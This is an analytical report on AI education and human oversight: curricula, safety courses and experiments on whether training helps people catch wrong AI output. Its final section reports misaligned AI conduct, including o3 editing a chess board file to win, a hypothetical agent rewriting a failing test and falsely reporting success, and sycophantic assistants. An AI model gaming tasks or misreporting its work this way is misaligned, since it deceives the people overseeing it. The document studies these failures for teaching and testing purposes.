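About once a decade, professional bodies publish guidelines on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest edition, ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023, published in 2024), allots 12 of its 270 core hours to AI, or 4.4%. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines the core as what "every computer science graduate must know".

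| Unit in the AI chapter | Core hours | Subjects that appear in it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental issues | 2 | None |
| Search | 2 | None |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | 1 | None |
| Machine learning | 4 | Evaluation |
| Applications and societal impact | 3 | Specification, robustness, human oversight |

On the author's reading, evaluation scores 3 in ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, higher than in any national framework or public course scored earlier. Students learn to keep some data back for testing, choose a measure of performance, and estimate how a system will do on new cases. The suggested outcomes include building two or more simple systems and measuring the accuracy of each, and explaining what can go wrong with the evaluation itself. These are only illustrative, and a university could cover the topic in a lecture without any exercise.

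This testing mostly covers systems that sort things into classes, such as spam and not spam, where every case has a known answer. An agent with access to a refund system instead produces a series of actions and then a report on them. A graduate who understood the principle could still apply it to the agent, but the chapter doesn't require that, and its unit on agents has no core hours.

The other three subjects score 1. Specification is covered by "How to deal with underspecified or ill-posed problems", which is more about how a person frames a problem than how a system might exploit that framing. The point for robustness is generous and rests on a learning outcome about the "failure modes" of generative models. Oversight appears in "Human autonomy and oversight/regulations/legal requirements", one of six items under one of three topics in a three-hour unit. If a lecturer divided the time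 evenly, the item would get ten minutes, including the time spent on law.

ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023) records that the committee lengthened the unit from two hours to three after a reviewer asked for more on ethics. The extra time was also meant for generative models. The chapter dates from 2023, before many companies used agents. It tells teachers to keep up with new developments and refers them to a separate chapter on society and ethics, which could add something on oversight.

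Universities do not have to follow the guidelines. Muzny and colleagues found no documented case of a university applying them to its whole curriculum, although Case Western designed its AI degree around the AI chapter.

Accreditation criteria have more force, because a degree that doesn't meet them can lose its accreditation. ABET, which accredits computing and engineering degrees in the United States, is preparing new criteria for AI degrees. The draft in CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) lists seven fundamental topics, including "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Graduates would also have to be able to "design, implement, and evaluate AI-based solutions". The draft scores 1 for evaluation and, if "secure" covers hostile inputs, 1 for robustness. It doesn't mention human oversight. ABET's computing commission approved the draft in July 2026, and CSAB (2026)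 expected a final vote on 6 November, with the criteria taking effect in autumn 2027 if it passed.

Ordinary computer science degrees will not have a similar requirement. CSAB, which develops ABET's computing criteria, dropped a proposal to require substantial coverage of AI in these degrees after reading the public's comments.

### Building systems and watching them

Audits of course content suggest that degrees prepare students less for monitoring AI systems in use than for building them. Schleiss and colleagues examined the module descriptions of the German engineering degree, which five universities run jointly, and found a strong emphasis on developing and prototyping AI systems and less on deploying, monitoring and maintaining them. Skills with servers and cloud applications, for instance, appeared only in one project module. Module descriptions can leave out a lot, but the researchers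 had no incentive to find this gap, and they judged the curriculum favourably overall.

Degree advertising shows the same emphasis. *Artificial Intelligence bs*, from Christopher Newport University in Virginia, promotes a five-course core of "The topics practitioners are shipping this year". Applicants probably want these topics, and students who have trained a model have at least seen one fail.

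Courses on programming with AI ought to be different, because their students mainly supervise a machine that writes the code. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) categorised the learning objectives of 12 such courses. Six aimed to teach good practice with AI tools, and five aimed to teach students to evaluate software and AI output. Only two aimed to teach students to decide when to trust AI, and only two to analyse its limitations. The sample is small, the subject is new, and a teacher may cover trust regularly without listing it as an objective. Still, a programmer who can tell good code from bad hasn't necessarily learned to check whether an AI agent weakened a test to make its code pass.

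In Bangladesh, some students don't get as far as building a model. Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, reviewed 35 computing programmes and compared five leading departments with "top global programs". They also interviewed 25 students, 9 teachers and 25 people in industry. One student had derived the mathematics of neural networks by hand but never trained one, and missed the intuition that comes from "seeing models learn and fail in practice". Several students blamed a shortage of suitable computers. A lecture on evaluation is a poor substitute for seeing a model do well on one set of data and badly on another.

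None of the five departments had a dedicated course in AI ethics. A manager blamed this gap for the faults in an essay-scoring system that a new graduate built for a government project. He said the system put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal data, and the company lost a major contract.

The comparison is weaker than the interviews. Sultana and colleagues don't name the "top global programs", and they credit those programs with dedicated ethics courses, which most American AI majors don't require either. They also report 59 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each but only about six hours of recordings, so either they didn't record every interview in full or at least one of the figures is wrong.

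### Harms and where they come from

A student can learn that AI systems treat some people unfairly without learning how a system comes to do so. Zare and colleagues examined whether courses connect the two. They began with three courses at their own university, added others from public collections of syllabuses, and confirmed 16 as relevant. Their findings come from the six they have mapped in depth. All six covered harms such as bias, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs, as expected, since the sample included only courses that dealt with AI's effects on society.

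The six explained those harms in very different ways. Some traced them to a choice of data, model or test. Others criticised whole platforms without always identifying what in the system had produced the harm. Courses with a lot of technical depth tended to explain mechanisms well but neglect governance and communication, while the socially critical ones had the opposite weakness. Projects built around a single case did best at combining the two.

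An algorithm that guided care for millions of American patients underestimated how ill Black patients were, because its designers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Less is spent on patients with less access to care, even when they are just as ill as others. This is a specification failure, as the term is used here, because the designers wanted to predict illness but chose cost as the target. Someone who knew that algorithms can be biased, without knowing how, might have checked only whether race was among the inputs.

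Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* and ask whether courses would prepare anyone to spot the next one. They searched the web for programmes between April and July 2026 and examined 36 at 21 American universities, from single courses to master's degrees. Two people coded what each programme advertised.

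| Subject advertised | Programmes (of 36) | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 29 | 80.6% | 65.0% to 90.2% |
| How the data arose, or what its limits are | 8 | 22.2% | 11.7% to 38.1% |

Of the 29 programmes that covered ethics, 22 didn't teach the second subject. None of the seven master's degrees did either. Giancotti and colleagues mention two courses that show it can be taught. In one, students work with intensive-care doctors to learn how entries get into a patient's record. In the other, they spend a semester on whose data developers use.

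The gap may be a little smaller than the table shows. The researchers counted any public mention of fairness, privacy or regulation as ethics but set a higher bar for data, and they counted a topic as absent if it wasn't mentioned. They didn't keep the coders' original scores, so nobody can calculate how closely the two coders agreed. They also used the programmes they could find online, not a random sample. Even with the loosest definition of teaching about data, the share of programmes that teach it rises only to 30.6%.

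### Ethics courses and alignment

Ethics courses usually start from the harm AI may do to people. Possible topics in *Trustworthy AI, Spring 2026*, a course for graduate students in any subject, include bias, misinformation, intellectual property, ethical frameworks, and human oversight and governance. Other courses commonly cover privacy, accountability and the effect on jobs. Most of these questions arise even when a system does exactly what its operator wanted. For example, a camera network that reliably identifies protesters in a crowd may be aligned with the aims of the police force that bought it.

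Alignment starts from the gap between what people intended and what the system pursues. Ethics students looking at the agent that closed 400 complaints without paying anyone might ask whether a company should let software decide who gets a refund, and who is responsible for the unpaid customers. Alignment students would ask how the agent came to aim at closing tickets, and which test would have revealed this before launch. The ethics students would be better prepared to argue that the company shouldn't use the agent for refunds, but the alignment students would be more likely to find out what it had done.

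The health algorithm belongs in both classes because it was unfair to Black patients and was also optimised for a stand-in for what its designers intended. Human oversight belongs in both too. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI list it and technical robustness alongside fairness and privacy, so a course that followed them closely would cover two of the four subjects on the coding scale.

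The share of American AI majors that require an ethics course, 37.9%, is a poor guide to how many teach students to catch misaligned systems. Some of those courses will never mention misalignment, and some machine-learning courses elsewhere will. For example, Case Western Reserve University's *Artificial Intelligence, BA* requires a "Societal Impact Course", but it isn't clear from the name whether the course covers misalignment.

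There is a fair argument for putting ethics first when a timetable has room for only one such course, because biased and intrusive systems already harm people and a graduate who joins a bank or a hospital will probably encounter one. But adding alignment to an existing course takes little time or equipment. The paperclip assignment took one week of an introductory course and required no equipment beyond a free game.

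### University courses in AI safety

Courses devoted to AI safety are new. *About This Course*, written by the teacher of one in early 2024, describes it as the fifth regular alignment course at a major university that the teacher knew of, and dates all but one of the others to the previous six months. There are now many more, mostly for graduate students.

Harvard's *CS 2881R*, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, has the best published record. It covered technical problems in alignment and safety as well as AI's effects on society, and students had to be comfortable with proofs, probability and the basics of machine learning. Demand seems to have been high, because *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) told Harvard and MIT students to submit a first homework to apply for a seat. At each lecture, a group of students presented a small experiment of their own, according to *Learnings from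 AI safety course so far*. One group studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way also misbehaves in others. This kind of practice earns a 3 for evaluation.

Harvard sent its evaluation form to 65 students, the nearest thing to an enrolment figure, and 44 responded. Harvard's *2025 Fall Individual Report FAS-COMPSCI 2881R-Topics in Foundations of ML* (2025) shows that 66% of the 35 who rated the course overall called it excellent. These students had competed to get in, so their rating is weak evidence of how students would rate a compulsory version.

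*AI Safety*, a module at the University of Tübingen in Germany, covers hostile inputs, hidden instructions, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Students take a closed-book exam and complete a project, so the module scores at least 2 for robustness and very likely 3. It takes 180 hours of work, about 15 times what CS2023 gives to all of AI, though the CS2023 figure counts only teaching hours. But the university offers the module irregularly, and its page for summer 2026 lists master's students as the audience.

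UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S*, running in autumn 2026, covers specification most fully. It deals with cases where nobody can supply the right objective, which machine-learning courses normally assume someone has done. Students learn methods for inferring what people want from their demonstrations, preferences and feedback. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto for 2026–27, spends a week on agents and their incentives, including corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it). UC San Diego has also run *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, and UC Santa Barbara has run *AI Alignment*.

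A few courses are open to a wider audience. The University of Hong Kong offers *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* in its general-education programme for undergraduates. The course introduces alignment and governance, along with philosophy and the possibility that AI could be catastrophic for humanity. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day course held in October 2025, had lectures for any student at the university, but only students in one doctoral programme could attend the afternoon labs, where people practise.

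No compulsory course that the author scored is devoted to AI safety or alignment, and neither CS2023 nor the draft ABET criteria call for one. A degree somewhere may still require one, since the American survey's categories can't rule that out. Oxford's doctoral students may also have had to attend their labs, though having reserved places doesn't show that attendance was required. Whole degrees in the field are at an earlier stage. The organisers of the *AI evaluation programme*, a course in testing advanced AI, describe it as "a foundation for the first MSc in the field".

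## Whether training helps people catch wrong AI output

Researchers test whether trained people catch more mistakes by giving them AI answers, some known to be wrong, and recording what they do. Several teams have done this, often with training that resembles the public courses, such as a short text, a workshop or an overview of prompting. The results are mixed, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports the same for other attempts to improve how people rely on AI. The results are also easy to misread, because people can rely on AI too much or too little.

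### Over-reliance, under-reliance and sensitivity

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Suppose an AI tool drafts ten replies to customers, and five give the wrong returns deadline. A clerk who sends all ten over-relies five times. A clerk who rejects all ten never over-relies, but she throws away five good replies. She would get full marks on a test containing only the wrong replies, even though she can't tell them from the good ones.

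Researchers therefore have to measure both. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, gives them a way to do it, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory separates how well someone discriminates from how suspicious they are in general. The first is called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

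d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1, and 16% to about −1. Someone who rejects 84% of wrong advice and 16% of right advice therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who rejects both equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they reject 10% or 90% of the advice.

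General suspicion is called the criterion, written c:

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]

A lower c means that the person rejects more. If a course lowered c but left d′ unchanged, its graduates would catch more errors, but only because they rejected more of everything.

### Reading about AI's faults

In October 2024, final-year students at ten Estonian high schools solved eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru, 2025, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). Puppart and Aru had picked four puzzles that ChatGPT solved correctly and four that it got wrong in a plausible way. For each puzzle, the students saw ChatGPT's working and decided whether to use its answer.

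Before accepting or rejecting a set of answers, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. This took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 students read only a general introduction. Those who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1%, a statistically significant difference.

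The author worked out d′ from these group averages.

| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| z for wrong advice | 0.033 | −0.148 |
| z for right advice | −0.336 | −0.874 |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |

On these figures, the readers became more sceptical but no better at telling correct AI output from incorrect. They accepted or rejected output correctly 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students who had read only the introduction. Their criterion, which measures bias towards accepting or rejecting, was 0.15, against 0.51 for the other students. Their d′, which measures the ability to tell correct output from incorrect, was about half as large.

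The text may simply have put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because they think a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. But over-reliance did fall by seven points, as it would with a mild aversion, and an effect that small would usually go undetected in a study of this size.

The sample is tiny, and the d′ values are rough. Each student saw only four right and four wrong answers, so a single decision moved a student's rate by 25 percentage points. A quarter of the students rejected no right answers, which makes z infinite for them without a correction. Averaging across a group doesn't solve this problem. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, a test that nobody in the other group could fail. This may favour the text slightly, because it removes some of the least careful students from only one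 group.

In the puzzles, students also often noticed a fault but failed to correct it. Across both groups, they rejected wrong advice 69 times and then had to choose an answer themselves, but they chose correctly only 22 times. An office equivalent would be a clerk who rightly distrusts the AI's returns deadline but replaces it with another wrong date.

Slower thinking did not reliably help either. Students who took longer to consider advice were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. Telling people to "stop and think" might therefore make them more suspicious without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

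Reading has worked better in other studies. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people over-relied on an AI system less after being warned that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. Both trials used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning was also more specific than a list of general limitations, because it described when the system would perform worse.

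### Practising on examples

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French middle school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the exercises came from the later test.

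Two days after the training, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't each worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for the untrained pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and they scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

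Trained pupils accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, close to the other group's 79.2%, so they had not become suspicious of everything. Their d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from weak ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed, which would explain why the clearest difference was in follow-up questions.

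These values are also a check on the Estonian calculation. Clerc and colleagues computed d′ for each pupil and then averaged the results. Calculating d′ from the group percentages instead gives 0.62 and 0.38, which are both about 0.1 too high, but the gap between the groups is almost the same.

The study may overstate how much the workshop helped. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random, so the trained classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. All the pupils came from one school, and nobody tested them again after the two days. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which most adults would have to do with a doubtful AI answer.

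Training built around examples has also helped adults at work. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and then judged about 40 more. The expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones and pointed out faults such as impossible hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. The analysts practised on new examples several times during the session. The expert also warned them not to rely on any single clue.

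Their ability to tell fake images from real ones, measured by d′, rose by a statistically significant 0.36. Their readiness to call an image fake hardly changed, so the improvement was not just a result of greater suspicion.

Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall and by 14 on real images, but these gains look too large. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the training and a second set afterwards, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers treat the difference between the two groups' improvements as the effect of training, but that difference mainly reflects which set was harder. The fair comparison is between trained and untrained analysts looking at the same images. By this report's calculation from the published coefficients, trained analysts scored 78% and untrained analysts 72% on one set, and 73% and 68% on the other.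 Most of this gain of five or six points came from catching more of the AI-generated images. The d′ result averages across the two orders, so it doesn't have this problem.

Earlier training with images had often produced the pattern seen in Estonia. Kamali and colleagues describe a study in which people became nearly 20 points better at spotting fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. In another study, a written checklist of clues without examples or feedback made no significant difference.

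It is less clear whether this success would carry over to written work. Many AI-generated images contain visible flaws, and an expert can show people where to look. But a wrong sales figure in a summary looks the same as a right one, so readers have to know the subject or open the source to catch it. Half an hour of looking at other wrong figures may not help much with either.

### Learning to write prompts

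The American and British courses focus heavily on prompting. The largest experiment on adults at work suggests that teaching prompting can help when the AI is good at a task and may do harm when it isn't.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting that included videos and documents. About half the consultants developed a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4. Both groups with AI did much better than the group without it, and the overview improved results a little further.

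The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but interviews with the company's staff included details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 would get the answer wrong if someone simply pasted in the material.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time |
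|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes |

Having AI clearly made the consultants less accurate. The further drop with the overview is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance 8% to 10% of the time if the overview had no effect. But consultants who saw the overview also finished significantly sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, which is consistent with their trusting the tool more and checking it less.

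Their mistakes may also have been harder for anyone else to catch. Graders who didn't know the right answer found recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive than those written without it, even when both were wrong. A manager who reviewed only the finished document would have had less reason to question it.

The experiment included only one task that GPT-4 got wrong, and today's far more capable models might well solve it. People still have to work out which tasks the current tool does badly, though. The overview taught the consultants how to use GPT-4 effectively, but there is no sign that it taught them to recognise a task on which GPT-4 would mislead them.

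*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied 60 people who ranked items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose own rankings were poor got worse advice, because the assistant tended to reflect their reasoning back to them. The participants then took a lesson on prompting, either general or focused on sycophancy, and tried again. After the lesson, the assistant copied their wrong rankings less and gave better advice, but the advice still contained some of their mistakes.

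These preliminary results are interesting because sycophancy is closer to misaligned behaviour than anything else in these experiments. An assistant may repeat a user's mistake to please them, even when it could give the right answer. People who learn to withhold their own opinion when asking for advice make this less likely, but they don't necessarily get better at noticing it.

Learning to prompt doesn't seem to teach people to check AI output. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) followed data science students who saw demonstrations and had extra time with AI tools. Their prompts became clearer, but they still found it hard to evaluate the responses. Technical experience was the best predictor of success in their homework.

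### Trained physicians and seeded errors

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. That is far more training than any of the groups above received, and more than most people would get from a national programme. In summer 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, with optional access to ChatGPT's suggestions.

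Half the physicians could consult ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. The group with the altered suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The group with the altered suggestions also put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

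The trial clearly shows that bad advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course. If the same errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 30 points, the course would have prevented more than half the damage, but if untrained physicians had also lost 14 points, it would have prevented none. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more groups, both untrained, with one given sound advice and the other given advice with seeded errors.

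Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If so, the physicians might have done just as badly after a wrong suggestion from a colleague, and the result would be weak evidence of automation bias. Giving some physicians the same errors under a consultant's name would test this. Patients are in the same danger either way, but the training needed may differ. A course on how language models fail addresses excessive trust in machines, while people who too readily accept any plausible suggestion may need practice in forming their own view first.

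Job experience gives people some protection against wrong AI output. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

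*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The very experienced radiologists would have classified most of those mammograms correctly on their own, so they had the medical knowledge but gave up their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians seem to do this more when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Whether they see it first depends partly on how employers arrange the work.

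Employers can also change what the software shows. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the software displayed accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's suggestions. This result concerns software rather than teaching, but it suggests that the physicians' training had left room for improvement.

Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian centre. Those with previous training in AI governance were more likely to follow the rules for using an AI warning system, but the link weakened once the researchers adjusted for how much the nurses knew about AI law. That adjustment could hide a real benefit, because if training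 works by increasing nurses' knowledge, comparing only nurses with equal knowledge removes the effect. The survey also can't rule out that more careful nurses were more likely to seek training.

### Feeling AI-literate

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they have done with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study led by Aalto University in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. People with higher AI literacy were more confident, and their estimates were less accurate. A second study with 452 people found the same.

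Most participants asked the AI only once per question and accepted its answer. People who work this way get few clues about which answers are wrong.

AI literacy and overconfidence are correlated, but this doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. People who already trusted AI may have learned more about it. Overestimating a total score is also different from accepting a particular wrong answer, so the more literate users might have caught as many errors as anyone else. Overconfidence could still matter at work, because people who think they did well have less reason to check again.

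Asking people how much they learned from a course can't show whether they would catch more AI errors. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an interactive lesson on American adults in December 2025. Those who took it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, against 51.4 in the control group, which may reflect real learning. Among the French pupils, questionnaire scores for attitudes to AI had almost no correlation with scores on the science problems (r = 0.01). The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they rejected more of its correct answers.

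Self-ratings are nevertheless the usual measure of AI literacy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do. Singapore's self-assessment quiz and Britain's planned skills surveys may also fail to show what people can do.

### When errors are rare

Half the advice in the Estonian study was wrong, and the physicians who received flawed suggestions encountered errors in half their cases. Most office workers would stop using a tool that was wrong that often. When errors are rarer, rejecting good answers does more harm.

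Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI answers, 20 of them wrong, and its staff reject right and wrong answers at the same rates as the Estonian students did.

| Staff who had read | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 10 | 361 |
| The introduction only | 9 | 187 |

With the full text, the office's staff would catch one or two more errors but reject about 174 more good answers. They would probably soon stop following the text's advice. The extra checking might still be worthwhile if a missed error could kill someone.

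Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for how much evidence a person should want before rejecting an answer. In words, it is:

β* = (share of answers that are right / share that are wrong) × (stakes when an answer is right / stakes when it is wrong)

The stakes for a right answer are the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it. For a wrong answer, they are the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If half the answers are wrong and the stakes are equal, β* is 1, and a person should reject any answer that looks more likely to be wrong than right. If only 2% are wrong and the stakes are still equal, β* is 49, so a person should need much stronger signs of an error before rejecting an answer. At that error rate, β* is 1 only if the stakes are 49 times higher for a wrong answer than for a right one.

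The right level of suspicion therefore varies by job. The American text-message course tells people to match their caution to the consequences, but workers also need to know roughly how often their own tool is wrong on their own tasks. A general course can't tell them that error rate, but their employer could measure it.

Rare errors are also harder to catch. AHRQ, a US agency for health research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system seldom makes mistakes, and then miss the few it does make. People in a trial expect errors and usually find one within a few minutes, so they may catch a larger share than they would in everyday work after, say, 300 correct answers in a row.

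### Length, practice and feedback

Three of the studies provide enough information to compare changes in both discernment and suspicion.

| Training | Length | Practice | Difference in d′ | Readiness to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text for Estonian students | About 4 minutes | None | −0.36 (approximate, not tested for significance) | Higher |
| Workshop for French pupils | 2 hours | Judging AI answers and revising prompts | +0.25 (not significant) | No significant difference |
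| Session for US analysts | 30 minutes | Applying clues to new images | +0.36 (significant) | No significant difference |

Practice seems to explain these results better than session length does, since the clearest improvement came from a session a quarter as long as the workshop. But the three groups differed in almost every other way, including age, motivation and what they had to judge. Judging photographs, suggested prompts and maths advice may not be equally easy to teach. A proper test would teach two groups the same content and let only one practise.

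Feedback probably matters too, because people need to find out which of their judgments were wrong, although none of these three studies isolates its effect. The kind of help people get may also affect whether they learn. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a month-long study, 67 people judged whether news items were real and then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Their accuracy rose by 21% during the discussions, but by the fourth week they were 15.3% less accurate on new items without the chatbot than they had been at the start. The study tested help with the task rather than a course in AI literacy, but it suggests that people can be given the right answer many times without learning to find it themselves.

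A better exercise would make people commit to a judgment before they see the answer and mix planted errors with sound material. Peh and colleagues, whose institute is developing a commercial test of AI skills, place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a candidate who rejects everything unusual loses marks. When they told a language model to state something false about the candidate's materials, it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the exercise away. They now insert the errors with ordinary code after the model has replied.

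The American text-message course is more like the Estonian text than the analysts' session, because most of its quiz questions about errors don't require learners to find one. The course lasts a week, so it may still work better than four minutes of reading, but nobody has published a test.

How long any benefit lasts is mostly unknown. The analysts and the Estonian students were tested straight after the training, and the French pupils two days later. An older campaign, Facebook's tips for spotting false news, gives some reason for concern. An evaluation cited by Kamali and colleagues found that the tips improved Americans' ability to tell true news from false by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last. Workers may not meet a serious AI error until months after they earn a badge. Testing the same people again after six months would cost little for a programme that already has their phone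 numbers or email addresses.

In all these studies, people judged an answer, a prompt or an image in front of them, which is output checking or something close to it. Nobody had to find out whether an agent had done what it reported. A review cited by Peh and colleagues found no validated test of the full set of skills an individual needs to control AI agents. Testing these skills is difficult partly because an agent may not misbehave during the test. Peh and colleagues ran an agent overnight on a stream of messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It made no improper refunds or cancellations, even when its own instructions were a single line. To find out whether people notice a misbehaving agent, researchers would probably have to use a recorded failure or plant one.

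## What misaligned behaviour looks like to the person using the system

Researchers and users have already recorded many examples of misbehaviour that a course or test could use. An AI system may do what a task literally says but miss its purpose, report work it hasn't done, or agree with the user against the evidence. It may also do things it wasn't permitted to do, or behave differently when it meets something unusual or hostile. Some of these faults are much easier for the user to notice than others. Most of the cases below come from tests, some designed to provoke a failure, so they are better evidence of what each fault looks like than of how often it happens.

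### Meeting the letter of the task

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess program it could not beat. The model edited the file that stored the board. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) cites Palisade's August 2025 revision, in which o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won by playing chess. An older model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

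People who ask for a win at chess mean one earned by playing, so the models' behaviour is misaligned under the definition used here. Ward argues that nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they had, but that is true only of the literal instruction to win. A better objection is that o3 had no honest way to succeed, so the 88% figure can't be applied to ordinary work. But offices also set impossible tasks. If nobody could settle 400 complaints by Friday, the complaints agent was in much the same position as o3.

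A user who looked only at the result would see a won game. The task was misspecified, since the board file was supposed to record a win, but o3 could make it show one without winning. Replaying the moves from the opening would reveal this, because they wouldn't lead to the final position.

A similar check works for software. Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign postcode, and an AI agent is asked to fix it. The agent reports that every test passes, which is true only because it rewrote the failing test. The shop's manager can't read the code, but she can enter a French postcode and see that the page still crashes.

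Passing tests can also make an agent's work look better than it is when the agent hasn't cheated. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, which measures what AI agents can do, judged an agent's work on 18 problems from two open-source software projects, both by running the original programmers' tests and by having the work reviewed by hand. METR suspected that AI systems do much better on work a computer can score, which would lead people to overestimate how useful the systems are for everything else. The manager with the French postcode can send the work back without knowing whether the agent cheated or simply did a poor job.

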